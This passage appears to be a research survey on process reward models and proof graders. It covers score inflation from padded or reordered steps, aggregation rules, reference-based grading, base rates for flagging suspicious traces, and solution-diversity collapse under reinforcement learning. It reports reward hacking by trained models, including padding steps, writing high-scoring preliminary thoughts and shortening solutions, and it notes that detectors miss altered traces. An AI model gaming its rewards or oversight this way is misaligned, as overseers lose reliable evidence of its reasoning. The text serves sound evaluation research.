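| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

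Words of confidence did much less harm. They cost no scorer more than 0.020 in correlation, and inflated between 2.8% and 13.9% of scores.

RLHFlow's scorer looks the most robust, but its scores were barely related to correct answers to begin with. A small Llama model, asked to output 1 for a sound trace and 0 for a flawed one, is a more interesting comparison because it started at 0.340 and never lost more than 0.014. However, it can only output 1 or 0, which hides small shifts that would show up in the other scorers.

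Length alone doesn't explain the effect of restated steps. Neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth as much as restatements did.

The effect of reordering is harder to interpret. The study averages the step scores, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the scores of individual steps must have changed. This is expected if each score estimates the chance of success. Suppose the scores for trace 1 are 0.60 after the first line, 0.90 after "each pair adds up to 101", 0.95 after "there are 50 pairs", and 1.00 at the end. If the model counts the pairs first, the second score might be only 0.70, because the harder part is still to come. The average then falls from 0.86 to 0.81, although both versions are equally good and end with the same score. Math-Shepherd's labels measure the chance of success, which may partly explain why reordering affects its scores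 so much.

Shihab and colleagues offer a different explanation, that reordering adds random noise to the scores. If the noise is unrelated to the original scores and to correctness, then

new correlation = old correlation × σ / √(σ² + ν²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the original scores and ν that of the noise. For Math-Shepherd's correlation to fall from 0.381 to 0.229, the noise would have to vary about a third more than the scores themselves. But noise of this kind would affect sound and flawed traces alike, whereas the study reports that flawed traces drifted towards higher scores and sound ones mostly stayed put. This is worse for an overseer than noise, because it makes flawed traces in particular look better.

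But some of the reorderings were not harmless. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered traces and judged 11.3% of the reorderings invalid, compared with 3.6% of the restatements. The researchers removed the invalid traces they found, but others probably remain outside the sample. For instance, Trace 1 contains no variables, so a program that tracks variables might put "Each pair adds up to 101" before the line that forms the pairs, and a lower score for that order would be correct.

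The study also counts a trace as correct if its final answer is right. Trace 5 would therefore count as correct, and a scorer that rightly gave it a low score would have a lower correlation. The correlations measure how well scores track final answers, which is only indirect evidence of how well they judge steps.

Sensitivity to order can even be useful. *CRoS* (2026) rewards a model when randomly scrambling the lines of its trace makes its answer less likely, on the grounds that the answer then depends on the reasoning. Unlike Shihab and colleagues' method, it is not designed to preserve dependencies between lines. The method could undervalue a trace that lists ten independent facts and then adds them up, since most scrambles of that list are harmless.

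### How padding changes the combined score

The way an overseer combines step scores can decide whether padding pays. If k steps have an average score of r, and a model adds m steps with an average of s, the new mean is

(k × r + m × s) / (k + m).

Suppose four steps score 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.80, and the model inserts two restatements that score 0.90 each, somewhere before the last step.

| | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last step | Product |
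|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| With two restatements | 4.60 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The mean rises by 9.5% although the weak step is no better than before. This is just under the threshold for inflation, and a third restatement would push it over. Restatements raise the mean only if they score above the trace's average, and they often don't. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 when the researchers added restatements, although 22.4% of traces gained more than 10%.

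Adding a step cannot raise the minimum score if the original steps keep their scores, as the calculation assumes. But a PRM scores each step in the context of earlier ones, so a restatement just before the lowest-scoring step could raise that step's score and therefore the minimum.

The choice matters more in training, where a model can learn to exploit the reward. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions without telling it the right answers. The reward came only from a medical PRM, and responses without a readable answer got none. Accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points when the reward was the minimum step score. When it was the mean, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points overall.

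Fan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which extra high-scoring steps offset a flawed one in the average. Dilution is unlikely to be the only cause, because a trace with one step at 0.40 would need at least 30 steps to average 0.98, even if all the others scored 1. The model probably also learned to replace risky steps with safer-looking ones.

*ScalePRM* gives a clearer case of padding. One of its rewards is 0.4 times the share of steps that the PRM marks correct, plus 0.6 times the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. Models trained on this reward split their work into extra sub-steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. If one step is wrong, that growth raises the reward by only about 0.01. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of traces, so even a small difference in reward can affect training when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict.

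Adding up the scores is riskier still, because every step with a positive score increases the total. In *Stop Summation*, this taught models to write preliminary thoughts that scored well without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. Using the minimum score instead largely prevented this, and the resulting models did about as well as models rewarded for right answers, with about 30% as many training steps.

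Scoring a trace by its lowest step score favours short traces. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step trace has a 35% chance of avoiding any low scores, compared with 90% for a one-step trace. *Stop Summation* observed models that shortened their solutions to a single step, or to none. It recommends also checking the final answers to a small share of the problems, and found that doing this for 10% of problems further reduced the exploitation.

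No single rule suits every scorer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that how well the last score works depends on whether people or an automatic method produced the training labels, and Zhang and colleagues later found the same. An overseer who chooses a rule only to discourage padding may therefore get a less accurate score.

### Reworded steps and the wrong question

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested invariance and sensitivity. It used solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error. GPT-4o made four kinds of change to these solutions that should not affect the score and four that should. The study tested a Qwen scorer using the minimum step score and a Skywork scorer using the last step's score. The table gives the average change in score.

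| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

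Most scores moved by less than 0.1 after a change in wording. This is good evidence of invariance, though it may slightly overstate it. GPT-4o checked whether the rewritten traces kept their meaning, and people reviewed only those whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. Looking for faulty rewrites only where the score moved a lot tends to remove evidence against the scorer.

The reward models were less consistent at catching errors. According to the paper, Qwen often kept its high score when the question was swapped, while Skywork usually lowered its score. But the paper's averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20). Both drops are small for a solution to a different problem, so an overseer shouldn't rely on either model to catch such a mismatch.

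A high score may not always be a mistake here. If we paste trace 1 under a question about the length of a rope, every line is still true. A scorer that judges only whether each line is true could reasonably accept them all, so an overseer also has to check the trace against the question, as in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment.

The way each study combines scores may also explain Skywork's weak response to unfounded assumptions. If a model adds an assumption and never uses it, the solution can still end correctly, so a forecast at the last step need not fall. Taking the minimum across steps preserves any low score given to the bad step. Even so, Qwen's results were split, with some scores dropping by a full point and many barely changing.

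A scorer that passes tests on fixed traces can still be unsafe to train on. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on PRM scores alone, its reward rose above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%.

### Why one study finds invariance and the other does not

The phrases that Shihab and colleagues added to make steps sound confident had little effect, much like the rewording that Tiwari and colleagues tested. The problems in *EST-PRM* came from adding and moving whole steps, which Tiwari and colleagues didn't try. Their "reordering" rearranges the wording within a step, for example from "Josh has 2 apples and got two more, so he has 4" to "Josh has 4 apples, since he had 2 and got two more", but keeps the steps in the same order.

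The two studies also combine the step scores differently. Shihab and colleagues average them for every PRM, including the Qwen scorer that both studies tested. The 47.6% inflation rate for restated steps therefore reflects Qwen combined with averaging, which lets high-scoring added steps raise the total. If the total had been the minimum step score, the restatements' own scores could not have raised it, so the rate might have been much lower. Neither study tested this by scoring the same altered traces with both rules.

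The two studies also use different thresholds. A score that rises from 0.30 to 0.34 has gone up by 13%, so one study counts it as inflated, but the rise is well within the 0.1 that Tiwari and colleagues treat as a small change. By their standard, Math-Shepherd's average shifts of −0.027 for restated steps and +0.021 for reordered ones would look like good invariance. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 is large by their measure but never counts as inflation in the other study. If scores can't exceed 1, a trace that starts above 0.91 can't become inflated.

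The relative measure is more useful to an overseer choosing among traces with similar scores, where a difference of 0.04 can change which one is chosen. The absolute measure is better for a fixed pass mark, unless many traces score close to it.

### Plausible mistakes that score well

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured how often step-level scorers accept wrong steps in PRMBench, another benchmark. The Qwen scorer accepted 95.4% of the right steps, but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. By contrast, GenPRM accepted only about 26% of the wrong steps, but it also rejected nearly half of the right ones. PRMBench covers simplicity as well as soundness, so some of its "wrong" steps may be needless rather than false.

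The paper traces the bias to the training labels. In the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, so a scorer can do fairly well by calling almost every step correct. But the imbalance seems to explain only part of the problem, because Qwen still accepted about 67% of wrong steps after further training on matched right and wrong steps with the ordinary method.

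They argue that accepting wrong solutions is worse than rejecting right ones when a scorer has to choose among many candidates. Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions are right, and the scorer accepts every right solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones. With enough candidates, the chance of selecting a right solution approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × α).

If p is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the limit is one in three, however many solutions the model writes. Lowering α to 0.25 raises the limit to one in two. If the scorer accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some right ones, enough attempts will produce a right solution that passes.

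This argument is sound for getting an answer, but it applies less well to training. If a scorer keeps rejecting a valid step, such as the identity in trace 4, the model becomes less likely to take the whole route that contains it.

### What the remedies cost

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer on pairs of steps that follow the same opening, and pushes the right step's score above the wrong one's. The loss for each pair is

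−log σ(score of the right step − score of the wrong step),

where σ is now the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so the scorer doesn't have to push a nearly right step all the way to 0.

PRISM cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Longer traces are more likely to contain a wrongly rejected step. If rejections were independent, the chance of accepting every step in a sound ten-step trace would fall from about two thirds to about a quarter.

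Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. On ProcessBench, the F1 score, which balances accepting sound solutions against finding errors, hardly changed on grade-school problems (81.8 to 82.4) and fell slightly on one set of olympiad problems (66.7 to 64.8). As a training reward for a small model, PRISM raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 31.2% to 42.5% but lowered it on olympiad problems from 5.0% to 4.0%.

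Shihab and colleagues tried to detect altered traces instead of retraining the scorer. Their best method scores the altered trace with both Math-Shepherd and the small Llama model, and flags it if the lower score is more than 10% above Math-Shepherd's score for the original. It caught 19% of the traces with restated steps and 34% of the reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of honest traces. But an overseer seldom has the original to compare with. The one method that didn't need the original looked for scores outside the normal range. It caught nothing, because altered traces get scores within that range.

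Another method subtracts 0.02 from the score for each step before making the same comparison. It caught 13% and 22%. As a scoring rule, it would also penalize all long solutions, even those without padding.

PRISM has a more specific problem with order. To get more wrong steps without paying for labels, it takes a later step from a trace and presents it as a bad next step. PRISM acknowledges that this step may be true, but says that it comes too early. In trace 1, "Each pair adds up to 101" comes before "There are 50 pairs", so this method could train a scorer to prefer "Each pair adds up to 101" as the step after the first line. The two lines are independent, so a scorer should ignore their order. A dependency graph could help by restricting these training pairs to later steps that use the step they skip.

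## Should a solution lose marks for departing from the reference?

A step-level reward model usually takes only a problem and a trace as input. People who mark mathematics competitions also have a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists how many points each part of the argument earns. Researchers who use language models as graders have to decide whether to give the models a reference and a scheme too. A grader with trace 1 as its reference can quickly detect that trace 5 has the wrong total for each pair, but it might also take marks off trace 4 for never mentioning pairs.

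### What a reference adds

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, make a strong case for references. They collected 435 proofs that three language models had written for 145 competition problems, and experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. The researchers then measured how far model graders were from the experts. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, where a positive bias means that the grader was too generous:

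| What the grader had besides the problem and the proof | Average error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The grader with no extra material was most generous to weak proofs (0 to 2 points), over-scoring them by an average of 1.7 points. For strong proofs (5 to 7 points) the pattern reversed, and the grader with both documents gave 0.8 points more than the one with neither. Ma and colleagues conclude that a grader working alone has trouble judging how far a proof has got, especially on problems it can't solve itself.

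One example is a proof that relied on a false inequality. The grader without a reference gave it 7 points, and the grader with both documents gave it 1. Of the 20 proofs on which the two graders disagreed most, 16 looked sophisticated but contained fundamental errors.

Some of the improvement may have occurred only because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When the researchers swapped in newly generated schemes, the average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20, so between a quarter and a third of the gain seems to depend on sharing the experts' scheme. The rest must have another cause, because the new schemes still worked much better than no material.

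The marking scheme also seems to matter more than the reference solution it is based on. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader on two sets of proofs written by language models. Giving it a reference solution similar to the proof being graded reduced the average error from 2.32 to 2.27 points on one set and from 1.76 to 1.58 on the other. Adding a marking scheme derived from that solution reduced the errors further, to 1.49 and 1.26.

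Even without a reference, this grader was good at separating complete proofs from incomplete ones. Its main weakness was partial credit, and it almost never gave a score below 3. This is fairly encouraging for grading trace 4, because a grader needs a reference least for a complete and correct proof by an unusual route.

A reference also helps only a grader that can follow it. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It measured agreement with human grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A reference and a marking scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, and no model scored above 0.53 without them. But some smaller models, including Qwen3-8B, did better without them. These models often couldn't follow the reference and made things up instead.

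### Making room for other routes

Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the marking scheme as a detailed guide rather than a rigid checklist. Their main instructions for model graders are similar, and describe the reference as "not necessarily the only valid solution". If a proof uses another valid method, the grader should match its steps to the parts of the scheme that play the same logical role. The grader should not deduct points just because the proof has a different order, different lemmas or a correct shortcut.

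They compared these flexible instructions with strict ones, which required the grader to penalize any departure from the scheme. The last two columns show how closely each grader's ranking of the three proofs of the same problem matched the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Grader | Error, flexible | Error, strict | Ranking, flexible | Ranking, strict |
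|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The strict instructions reduced the error of the two weaker graders. Ma and colleagues think this is because weaker models give too much credit when they have leeway. But all three graders ranked the proofs slightly less well under these instructions. Strictness seems to have corrected the weaker graders' inflated scores without helping them tell better proofs from worse ones, although with three proofs per problem, the ranking is only a rough measure of this.

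Flexible instructions can't fully compensate for a marking scheme that assumes one route. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes for this study from the reference solutions, and the experts who reviewed them complained that they usually gave partial credit for following the official solution. For one problem, the competition's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, while the generated schemes gave it for completing steps of the official solution. A student who proved a useful bound in some other way could earn points under the competition's scheme but none under the generated ones.

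Mahdavi and colleagues deal with alternative routes by collecting many reference solutions from an online forum. A model lists the two to five main ideas in each solution and groups the solutions that have the same ideas in the same order. The grader compares a new solution's ideas with each group's list, picks the group that matches the most ideas before the first difference, and uses a marking scheme written for that group. If someone on the forum has posted a telescoping solution, trace 4 can be compared with that instead of with trace 1.

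This is close to the main-idea view and has the same weakness, that people often disagree about which solutions are the same. Because order matters, it can also treat solutions as different when the dependence view would treat them as the same.

If a solution matches the scheme in most places but replaces one of the main steps, four rules apply:

- The new step must give an equivalent insight into the problem and lead to the same kind of result.
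- The steps after it must still follow.
- It must not contradict the reference.
- The solution must develop it fully. An incomplete alternative earns nothing, "even if the core insight is correct".

The second and third rules seem reasonable, since a valid step can't contradict a correct solution. The fourth is harsher on unusual approaches. Suppose one model writes the first two lines of trace 1 and stops, and another writes the identity in trace 4 and stops. If the reference uses pairing, the first model gets partial credit and the second gets nothing, even though only a routine sum remains after the identity. The rule may be a sensible precaution if the grader can't tell how far an unfamiliar solution has got, but it lowers marks only for solutions that depart from the reference.

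Suppose trace 1 is the reference and the marking scheme gives 3 points for pairing the numbers from opposite ends, 2 for showing that each pair totals 101, 1 for counting 50 pairs and 1 for the final total. The marks below compare the approaches on complete solutions and are based on reading the instructions, not on running the graders.

| Approach | Trace 3 (averaging) | Trace 4 (telescoping) |
|---|---|---|
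| No reference, check each step | 7 | 7 |
| Literal checklist | 1 | 1 |
| Flexible instructions | 7 | 7 |
| *RefGrader*, with only pairing solutions | 7, or less if the grader wants a proof of the average | 7, or very little if telescoping doesn't count as an equivalent insight |
| *RefGrader*, with solutions of all three kinds | 7 | 7 |

Trace 3 is easier to grade because each of its lines has a counterpart in trace 1. Trace 4 has no step corresponding to counting pairs, so a grader has to recognize that the telescoping argument doesn't need one.

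### How often do valid alternatives lose marks?

None of these studies breaks down its main results by whether a solution used the same method as the reference. We therefore have no measured error rate for valid solutions that use a different method, and the claim that modern graders treat them fairly rests more on the instructions graders are given than on evidence.

The closest evidence is a list of grading failures from Ma and colleagues. Their final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median or a similar summary of five runs of o3, each given both documents and flexible instructions. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more.

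In one of these, DeepSeek-R1 started with incorrect equations, then restarted and found a valid argument. Human graders marked the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt, an error that can bring the score of a fully correct proof close to zero. In another, o3 took a valid coordinate approach to a geometry problem but mislabeled one point. ProofGrader then treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified.

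Neither case clearly shows a penalty for taking another route. The first is about failed attempts, and an overseer could avoid that problem by grading only the steps that connect to the answer. In the second, the solution lost marks for the wrong label, not for using coordinates. A grader may find it harder to see that a slip is harmless when the reference has no corresponding step, but one example can't establish that.

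The study by Ospanov and colleagues can't settle the question either. They made their test solutions by putting errors into reference solutions, which gave them good control over each solution's errors. But the solutions therefore largely follow the reference's route, so a grader could do well by looking for places where the two texts differ.

The same design could cause problems in training. To produce more examples, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write flawed solutions, and let it paraphrase the reference closely whenever a solution was meant to earn full marks. Training on these examples raised a small Qwen model's agreement with the correct grades from 0.02 to 0.35, and a larger one's from 0.36 to 0.47. But a grader trained this way might also learn to reward proofs for resembling the reference.

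A simple, direct test would be to take complete proofs that experts gave 7 points and grade each one twice, first against a reference that uses the same route and then against one that uses a different route. Any drop in score with the second reference would be the penalty for departing from the reference. The groups in *RefGrader* already contain most of what this test would need.

### Rewards for resembling a reference

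Losing a few marks matters more when the score is a training reward. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using scores from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the reward. They first tested five sets of grading instructions on 438 human-marked solutions. They chose a strict version of the instructions from Ma and colleagues because its average error was 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version.

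They also tried adding a reference solution to the marking scheme. This slightly increased the error, from 1.19 to 1.26, and they left it out. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it used grades from Gemini 3 Pro, instead of human grades, as the standard.

The strict instructions still tell the grader to credit equivalent steps in a different valid method but, oddly, also to penalize the omission of any step in the scheme. Trace 4 could therefore earn full credit for its argument and then lose a point for not counting the pairs.

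Qu and colleagues measured each score relative to the average for the same problem. This suits GRPO, the training method they used, because taking a point off every solution in a group has no effect on training. But if only one route loses a point, so that traces 1 and 3 score 7 and trace 4 scores 6, the advantages are about +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and training makes telescoping less likely although all three traces are correct. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, deducting six points from trace 4 would give the same advantages as deducting one.

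It is unclear whether this happened to QED-Nano. Training with the strict grader raised its score on Ma and colleagues' problems from 33.3% to 44.9%. A human evaluator found its proofs clear and well structured, and noted that the model strongly preferred heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning favours this style, but they didn't measure whether the model used fewer approaches after training.

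Other training rewards directly favor traces that resemble a reference. One from September 2026, for models that answer questions about charts, rewards a trace for following a reference sequence of steps, called a gold outline. StructReward, from August 2026, also rewards overlap with a reference, but only if the answer is right. Both favor uniform traces because they are easier to audit. Someone reading a thousand solutions to similar problems can work faster if every solution takes the same steps in the same order.

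The sum from 1 to 100 shows what such rewards can do. Suppose that a trace's overlap is the share of trace 1's four lines that it matches, and that any last line ending in 5050 matches the last line of trace 1. The first reward below is the overlap alone. The second is 1 for a right answer plus the overlap, and 0 for a wrong answer. (Both formulas are simplified illustrations.)

| | Lines matched | Overlap alone | Overlap after a right answer |
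|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 (pairing) | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Trace 3 (averaging) | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Trace 4 (telescoping) | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Trace 5 (two errors that cancel) | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Trace 5 with only the first error, ending in 5000 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If overlap alone sets the reward, a wrong answer earns more than two correct solutions. Rewarding overlap only when the final answer is right fixes this, which is a good reason to prefer StructReward's condition. But trace 5 still earns more than traces 3 and 4, because it copies most of the reference and happens to end on the right number. Checking the steps before counting the overlap would remove trace 5's advantage, but the two valid alternatives would still earn less than trace 1.

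A small bonus for overlap can still be a strong incentive. When every trace in a GRPO group has the right answer, the whole training signal comes from overlap, however small the bonus. For traces 1, 3, 4 and 5, the advantages would be about +1.35, −0.96, −0.96 and +0.58. The pressure to imitate the reference is therefore greatest on problems the model already solves reliably, where it is most likely to have several good methods available.

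Taking marks off for departing from the reference might be acceptable for a narrow task with one standard procedure, such as reading two values off a chart and subtracting them. It is more harmful in mathematics, where a model that has stopped using telescoping sums may get stuck on a sum of squares. Whether uniform traces make it easier to notice a model that is misbehaving is a separate question.

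An overseer can get much of the convenience by rewarding a standard layout instead of a particular route. For example, each line could contain one claim and list the earlier lines it uses. Traces 1, 3 and 4 can all follow that format, and a reader could check any of them line by line.

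## When is a difference between traces evidence of a problem?

An overseer might also use differences between traces to look for problems. Suppose a model has solved a thousand sums by pairing and then solves one by telescoping. A difference like this is evidence of a problem only if it is more common when something is wrong than when nothing is.

Call a trace bad if the model cheated or if its conclusion rests on a broken argument, and sound otherwise. A sound trace can still contain a harmless slip. Suppose 1 trace in 100 is bad, and an overseer checks 10,000 traces for two signs (all the rates are invented):

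| | Unusual route | Step that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sound traces with the sign | 75% | 2% |
| Share of bad traces with the sign | 95% | 60% |
| Sound traces flagged, out of 9,900 | 7,425 | 198 |
| Bad traces flagged, out of 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Chance that a flagged trace is bad | 1.3% | 23% |
| Chance that an unflagged trace is bad | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Looking for unusual routes catches more of the bad traces than looking for steps that do not follow, but flagging an unusual route barely raises the chance of a problem above the original 1%. How much a flag raises that chance depends on how often it appears in bad traces relative to sound ones. That ratio is about 1.3 for an unusual route and 30 for a step that does not follow. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 30 gives 30 to 99, or a 23% chance of a problem. The 75% rate of unusual routes among sound traces is plausible,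 since SliceGraph put about three quarters of pairs of correct solutions in different families.

Real traces can contain many harmless errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three language models, and had physicists and other models look for the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of these, the model repaired the error, made it while only exploring or in a side remark, or reached a conclusion that the error did not affect. Only the other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. Among solutions with right answers, finding a false step therefore raised the chance that the solution lacked a valid argument from 1 in 77 to 1 in 12, but both figures are very rough because they rest on only two cases.

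A mismatch between what a model writes and what it does can also be harmless. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), people judged whether a driving model's stated reasoning matched its planned path. Only 27% of the cases they labelled as mismatches were unsafe, though the rate across all cases was lower, at 9%.

### What each kind of difference can show

| Difference | What it might indicate | Baseline needed | Has anyone measured it? |
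|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Very little | Variation when the same model gets the same prompt again | Yes |
| Order of steps | A result used before the model has derived it | How often sound traces do this | On artificial problems |
| Padding | An attempt to raise a score, or a habit from training | How often models pad when it earns them nothing | On artificial problems |
| Choice of method | A copied solution, or just another valid route | The mix of methods the same model uses on similar problems | For some models and tasks |
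| Unsupported step | A broken argument, or an answer from another source | How often sound traces of similar difficulty contain one | On artificial problems, and in a small physics sample |
| Premise from outside the problem | Leaked information, or background knowledge | How often models use outside facts on similar questions | Only roughly |
| Change with something the trace never mentions | A hidden influence | Variation between runs when that thing stays the same | Seldom |

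A model's wording can change between runs even when it is set to pick the most probable word every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. If "eggs" has a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%, a rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Final answers are often much more stable than wording, although the paper cites tests in which accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more between such runs.

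How much padding is normal can depend heavily on the question. In the artificial problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, the main model computed an unneeded quantity in 0.4% of its correct solutions to 20-operation problems. When the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity, this rose to 3.7%. The same change raised the rate from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra quantities would have been needed to answer the original question, so the model seems to have been following a habit from training. An overseer who applied the 0.4% figure to the new questions would see about nine times as much padding as expected, and might wrongly suspect an attempt to inflate a score.

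The baseline for unsupported steps changes with difficulty. Among correct answers to the hardest of these problems, 31.6% of traces were invalid. If the baseline were that high instead of the 2% in the table, a flag would raise the chance of a problem to only 1.9%.

*GRACE* found that, across four sets of questions, between 29% and 49% of steps contradicted the text the model was supposed to rely on, misread it or added something it did not support. But the researchers chose traces that were difficult to judge, so the ordinary rate is probably lower. Outside facts account for only some of these steps, and many outside facts are legitimate. For example, Trace 3 uses a rule about averages that the question doesn't mention. An overseer should worry more about a premise that the model had no proper way of knowing, such as the expected output of a hidden test.

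If a trace changes with something it never mentions, a reader can't explain the change from the text. Researchers test faithfulness by planting hints and looking for such changes, but one changed trace is weak evidence that the hint caused the change if the model often changes its method anyway. The overseer has to compare many runs with the hint against many runs without it.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow the range of solutions?

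Training can change how unusual a method looks by changing how often the model uses other methods. If training rewards only right answers, pairing and telescoping earn the same reward. But if the model already samples pairing more often, training will strengthen pairing more often. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) argue in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that limited sampling can suppress equally rewarded methods in this way, and that rare methods seldom return. If a model telescopes 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 traces will contain no telescoping, and if the rate falls to 0.2%, that share rises to 97%.

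Zhou and Li (2026) measured this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could calculate the share a model found in 320 attempts per puzzle. They tested small Qwen models at early and late stages of training with GRPO and with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

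| Training stage | Right on a single attempt | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, early | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, late | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, early | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, late | 42.9% | 26.8% |

The models solved more puzzles on each attempt but found fewer of the possible solutions. With PPO, the share of possible solutions found also fell from 56.4% to 28.6% on puzzles that the model solved at both stages, so failures on harder puzzles do not fully explain the decline.

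The late PPO model could still complete many of the missing solutions. When Zhou and Li wrote the first number and operation of a chosen type of solution, the model completed a solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without this help. Training had mostly reduced how often the model started these solutions.

They found similar narrowing in word problems. In one, a man bakes too many cookies, drops five and has 110 left. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. Afterwards, it did so in none of 64 attempts, and 53 of its solutions set up the same kind of equation. Working backwards is still a correct method, but it would now look very unusual from this model.

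d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used five kinds of task for which a program can identify both whether an answer is right and which solution it represents. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. For a small Qwen model, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods on each task.

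They also tested seven leading models without training them. GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 answers right on a set of graph-colouring problems, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. A colouring is a final answer, so this is only indirect evidence about routes of reasoning. They also had no versions of these models from before reinforcement learning, so they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the lack of variety.

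*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain assumptions, common training methods push most of the probability onto one strategy. The paper defines a strategy by how traces respond to training. Two traces are close if training on one makes the other more likely and if both respond similarly to training on any other trace in the sample.

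Closeness in this sense is not transitive, so Huang and colleagues count two traces as the same strategy only if they are close to exactly the same traces. This gives an equivalence relation, which avoids the problem of chains of small edits. But adding one trace to the sample can split a strategy if the new trace is close to some of its members and not to others. On competition problems, traces with the same recognizable method tended to reinforce one another more than traces with different methods.

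Other kinds of training can narrow a model's output more than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models, through each stage of training. One version lost 62% of the original variety in meaning when it learned from worked examples, then regained a little during reinforcement learning. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average but were much less accurate. The researchers removed the reasoning traces before measuring, so these figures describe the final responses. Zhou and Li looked at traces from Olmo 3 and found that the variety of first calculations hardly changed between learning from examples and the end of reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3%.

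Some variety is lost because the model gives fewer wrong answers. For mathematics, however, Karouzos and colleagues attribute 57% to 64% of the decline in variety to narrowing among correct responses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may have gained new reasoning abilities even if it solves fewer problems when given many attempts at each.

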